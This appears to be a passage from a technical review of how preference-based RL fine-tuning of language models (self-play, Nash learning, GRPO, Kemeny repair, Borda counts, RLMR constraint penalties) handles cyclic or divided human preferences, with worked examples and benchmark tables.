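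Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play can find a minimax winner. One learning algorithm can play against itself, instead of the usual two playing against each other, because the game is symmetric and two copies that start out the same make the same updates. The algorithm must be "no-regret", meaning its average reward approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If its total shortfall from that choice after T steps is Reg(T), the average of its T policies is within 2Reg(T)/T of a minimax winner.

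*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains towards the same solution, which it calls a Nash equilibrium, and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference policy. In one of its examples, three groups of people each have a firm opinion about only one pair of responses, and these opinions form a cycle. If the groups make up 30.3, 34.8 and 34.8 percent of the population, the equilibrium policy without the penalty produces two of the responses 34.8 percent of the time each and the third 30.3 percent. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always produces the same response, even though one of the others is preferred to it in 65 percent of comparisons.

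This contrast is stark partly because the example leaves out the drift penalty. The Bradley–Terry scores of the three responses are only about 0.03, 0 and −0.03. With a typical penalty weight of 0.04 and a reference policy that produces all three equally often, the reward-trained policy would produce them 59, 28 and 13 percent of the time, rather than producing only one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make these percentages more uneven.

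### Which guarantees carry over

The proof for SPO applies to the average of all the policies from training. To use that average, a developer would have to save every version of the model and pick one at random for each request. The practical version of SPO instead returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

Swamy and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for where it ended up on a plane, using circular preferences in which each direction lost to those just ahead of it. The minimax winner spreads its end points around the circle. During training, the robot's end point kept circling, so its behaviour matched the minimax winner only on average. A policy taken from any single moment in training would favour one direction.

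On a simpler task with three options, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a learned reward model drove the policy to a single option. With noisy preferences, SPO matched the reward model on some control tasks and did noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues link the worse results to the lack of a trained model that averages out the noise. They didn't test language models. They also note that their most efficient shortcut, comparing each new attempt with a stored queue of recent ones, doesn't work when every prompt needs its own comparisons.

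Munos and colleagues avoid the need for averaging. In their Nash-MD algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial one, and they prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium. But the proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately. In a language model, all responses depend on the same weights, so changing one response's probability changes others. They tested a version for language models on text summarisation, based on the same idea, but the proof doesn't cover it. Ordinary GRPO also lacks the blended opponent that makes the final policy converge.

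Vojnovic and Yun analyse GRPO itself, but they only describe policies that training could settle on. Their analysis leaves out clipping and doesn't show that training reaches those policies. However, the drift penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which tends to damp any rotation between styles.

All these results take the judge's preferences as given, so the equilibrium inherits any bias in the judge.

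### Repairing cycles

If a cycle is a mistake by the judge, removing it makes more sense than training towards a mixture. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues base their repair on the Kemeny rule from voting theory, which picks the full ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the judge reads each pair of styles eight times, and witty beats tender 7–1, tender beats threatening 6–2, and threatening beats witty 5–3.

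| Order, best first | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|
| Witty, tender, threatening | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |
| Threatening, witty, tender | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 |
| Tender, threatening, witty | 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 |

The other three orders contradict between 12 and 16 votes, so the rule picks the first order. Before the repair, each reply has one win, so the group gives no training signal. After the repair, the win counts are 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The threatening reply gets −1.22 even though it beat the witty one.

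Wang and colleagues prove that no complete order agrees with more votes than a Kemeny order, but a Kemeny order can still be wrong. Their shortcut, which settles the most lopsided pairs first, always finds a Kemeny order for three replies but may not for larger groups. If each pair is judged only once, every vote has the same weight, so the method's choice of which vote to discard is arbitrary.

When a cycle comes from real differences in taste, the repair imposes an order that the preferences don't have. If all three matches ended 5–3, each of the three orders in the table would contradict 11 votes, and one more vote could decide which style the policy learns to avoid. The cycles that Tripathi and colleagues counted in judges' verdicts could be of either kind.

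### A 60/40 split in taste

Most disagreements about taste don't involve cyclic preferences. Suppose 60 percent of readers prefer witty replies, 40 percent prefer tender ones, and the judge decides each comparison as a randomly chosen reader would. If the policy writes both styles equally often, witty replies win 55 percent of their comparisons and tender replies win 45 percent.

The tender style stays at the same disadvantage as it becomes rarer. When 90 percent of replies are witty, the expected win rate is 0.51 for witty replies and 0.41 for tender ones, so the gap is still 0.10. In the cycle, a rare style could do well because the style it beats had become common. Here the tender style loses to the only other style, so without a drift penalty it eventually disappears.

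Vojnovic and Yun provide a formula for how far this goes with the penalty. Let γ be the margin between the two preference probabilities, here 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and β the weight of the penalty. For groups of two, the majority style's share p satisfies

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,p_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where p_ref is its share under the reference policy. They cite 0.04 as the default β in a popular training library. With that value and an even start, a 60 percent majority ends up with 91 percent of the replies.

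Very large groups are harsher. Every response's win rate is then almost exact, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the margin altogether.

| Readers who prefer witty | Witty replies, groups of two | Witty replies, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 62% | 99.96% |
| 60% | 91% | 99.96% |
| 80% | 97% | 99.96% |
| 100% | 98% | 99.96% |

Groups of 8 or 16 should fall in between, because chance still has a large effect on their win rates. A judge that picks the same side every time, as judging models tended to in *Diverging Preferences*, would produce results like those in the bottom row even when readers are nearly evenly split.

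A minimax winner wouldn't preserve the tender style either. With only two styles and a 60/40 split in favour of wit, a policy that is always witty is the minimax winner, because it wins at least half the time against any other policy. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with a population split evenly between two options, where a slight error in a reward model can leave half the people unsatisfied. But with an even split, every policy is a minimax winner, including one that writes only witty replies. The game-theoretic objectives ensure variety when preferences form a cycle, but not whenever people disagree.

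### Borda counts and strong minorities

Conventional reward models combine conflicting tastes in a similar way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on many people's pooled preferences ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. A round-robin win rate estimates the same quantity, except that the other options are the policy's own responses.

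The Borda count ignores how strong people's preferences are. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. They would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, even though the minority who need it would benefit a great deal from hearing about it. The researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences is not always better, because it can let people with extreme views control the outcome.

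Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it collects. A more accurate judge therefore wouldn't fix the problem. The training data would need some measure of how strong each preference is, such as the monetary valuations they collected.

The Borda count also depends on which other options are present, which can temporarily favour a minority. Suppose the policy sometimes writes a sentimental reply, a weaker version of the tender one. The 60 percent rank witty first, tender second and sentimental last. The other 40 percent rank tender first, sentimental second and witty last. If the group contains one reply of each kind, the expected win rates are as follows.

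| Reply | Against witty | Against tender | Against sentimental | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witty | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tender | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Sentimental | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Most readers prefer the witty reply, but the tender one gets the highest reward because every reader prefers it to the sentimental one. The tender style keeps the highest reward as long as more than a fifth of the policy's replies are sentimental. Training soon makes sentimental replies rare, and the policy then shifts to the witty style.

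Outputs do become less varied during training, but the cause is not specific to comparative rewards. *RePO* (2025), citing three earlier papers, calls reduced diversity a common drawback of GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found a loss of distinct answers with an ordinary sample-wise reward. Without their diversity bonus, Cao and colleagues' pairwise rewards produced only slightly fewer semantic clusters than GRPO with separate scores. That difference fits the theory but could easily be chance, and counting clusters doesn't show whether a minority's preferred style survived.

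Reward models that predict a distribution, like those in *Diverging Preferences*, can help limit the damage by detecting where people or criteria conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without telling the model which was which. A standard reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25 percent of prompts designed to trick it. Using a pessimistic value from the predicted distribution reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. For matters of taste, though, using a pessimistic value would penalise any reply that some readers love and others hate.

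### Restoring an absolute floor

Replies should meet some requirements regardless of how they rank, such as staying in character or keeping to a word limit. Subtracting a fixed penalty from every reply that fails doesn't guarantee this under GRPO. If all four replies fail, their mean reward falls by the amount of the penalty, so their advantages stay the same.

Even in a mixed group, a well-written reply that breaks the rules can get a positive advantage. Suppose three replies fail the check and have writing scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.50, while a fourth passes with a writing score of 0.30. If the reward is the average of the writing score and a check score of 0 for a fail or 1 for a pass, the four rewards are 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.65. Their mean is 0.40, so the first reply gets a positive advantage.

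*RLMR* sets the penalty separately for each group. A writing reward model scores each response on its own, and a 72-billion-parameter language model checks a list of constraints, all of which must hold. If k of the n responses fail, Liao and colleagues subtract a penalty δ from each of the k, where

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max}^{\text{fail}} + n\,m - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here r_max^fail is the highest score among the failing responses, and m is the minimum distance by which failing responses should fall below the mean. Suppose responses A to D score 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75, only A fails the check, and m is 0.05. The smallest sufficient penalty is 0.107, which lowers A's score to 0.713 and the mean to 0.763. The advantages become −1.45 for A, 1.07 for B, 0.78 for C and −0.39 for D. Failing responses always get a negative advantage, but a passing response can get one too, as D does.

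If every response fails, n − k is zero and no penalty can work, because the responses in a group can't all score below the group's mean. *RLMR* therefore discards these groups and samples new prompts. It also discards groups whose scores are all very high or all very low, which requires sample-wise scores.

Liao and colleagues compared the method with training on either signal alone and on a plain average of the two. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B. The WriteEval win rate is against the best answers from six strong models. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a response follows instructions.

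| Training | WritingBench | WriteEval (%) | ComplexBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 83.4 |
| Writing scores only | 7.05 | 8.0 | 68.4 | 80.4 |
| Constraint checks only | 5.73 | 1.2 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4 | 73.9 | 84.0 |
| *RLMR* without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.3 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| *RLMR* | 7.93 | 11.6 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

(The paper's text gives 6.35 instead of 7.05 for the WritingBench score with writing scores only.)

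The penalty improved on the plain average in all four tests, and discarding groups added most of the remaining gain in writing. Results were similar for three other models, except that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored slightly lower on ComplexBench with *RLMR* (52.4 percent) than with the plain average (53.9 percent).

In a human evaluation on 200 requests, *RLMR* won 45.5 percent of comparisons against the policy trained on writing scores and 33.5 percent against the plain average. Ties were possible, so the second figure alone doesn't show that evaluators preferred *RLMR*. The abstract's win rate of 72.75 percent matches neither figure.

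The same penalty would work with win rates. If A to D have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and A breaks character, a penalty of 0.8 puts A 0.1 below the new mean of 0.3. Discarding groups in which every reply fails also needs only the checks. But both methods enforce only the requirements that a checker can decide. Four dull replies that stay in character and keep to the word limit would all pass, and the policy would still learn to imitate the least dull one.
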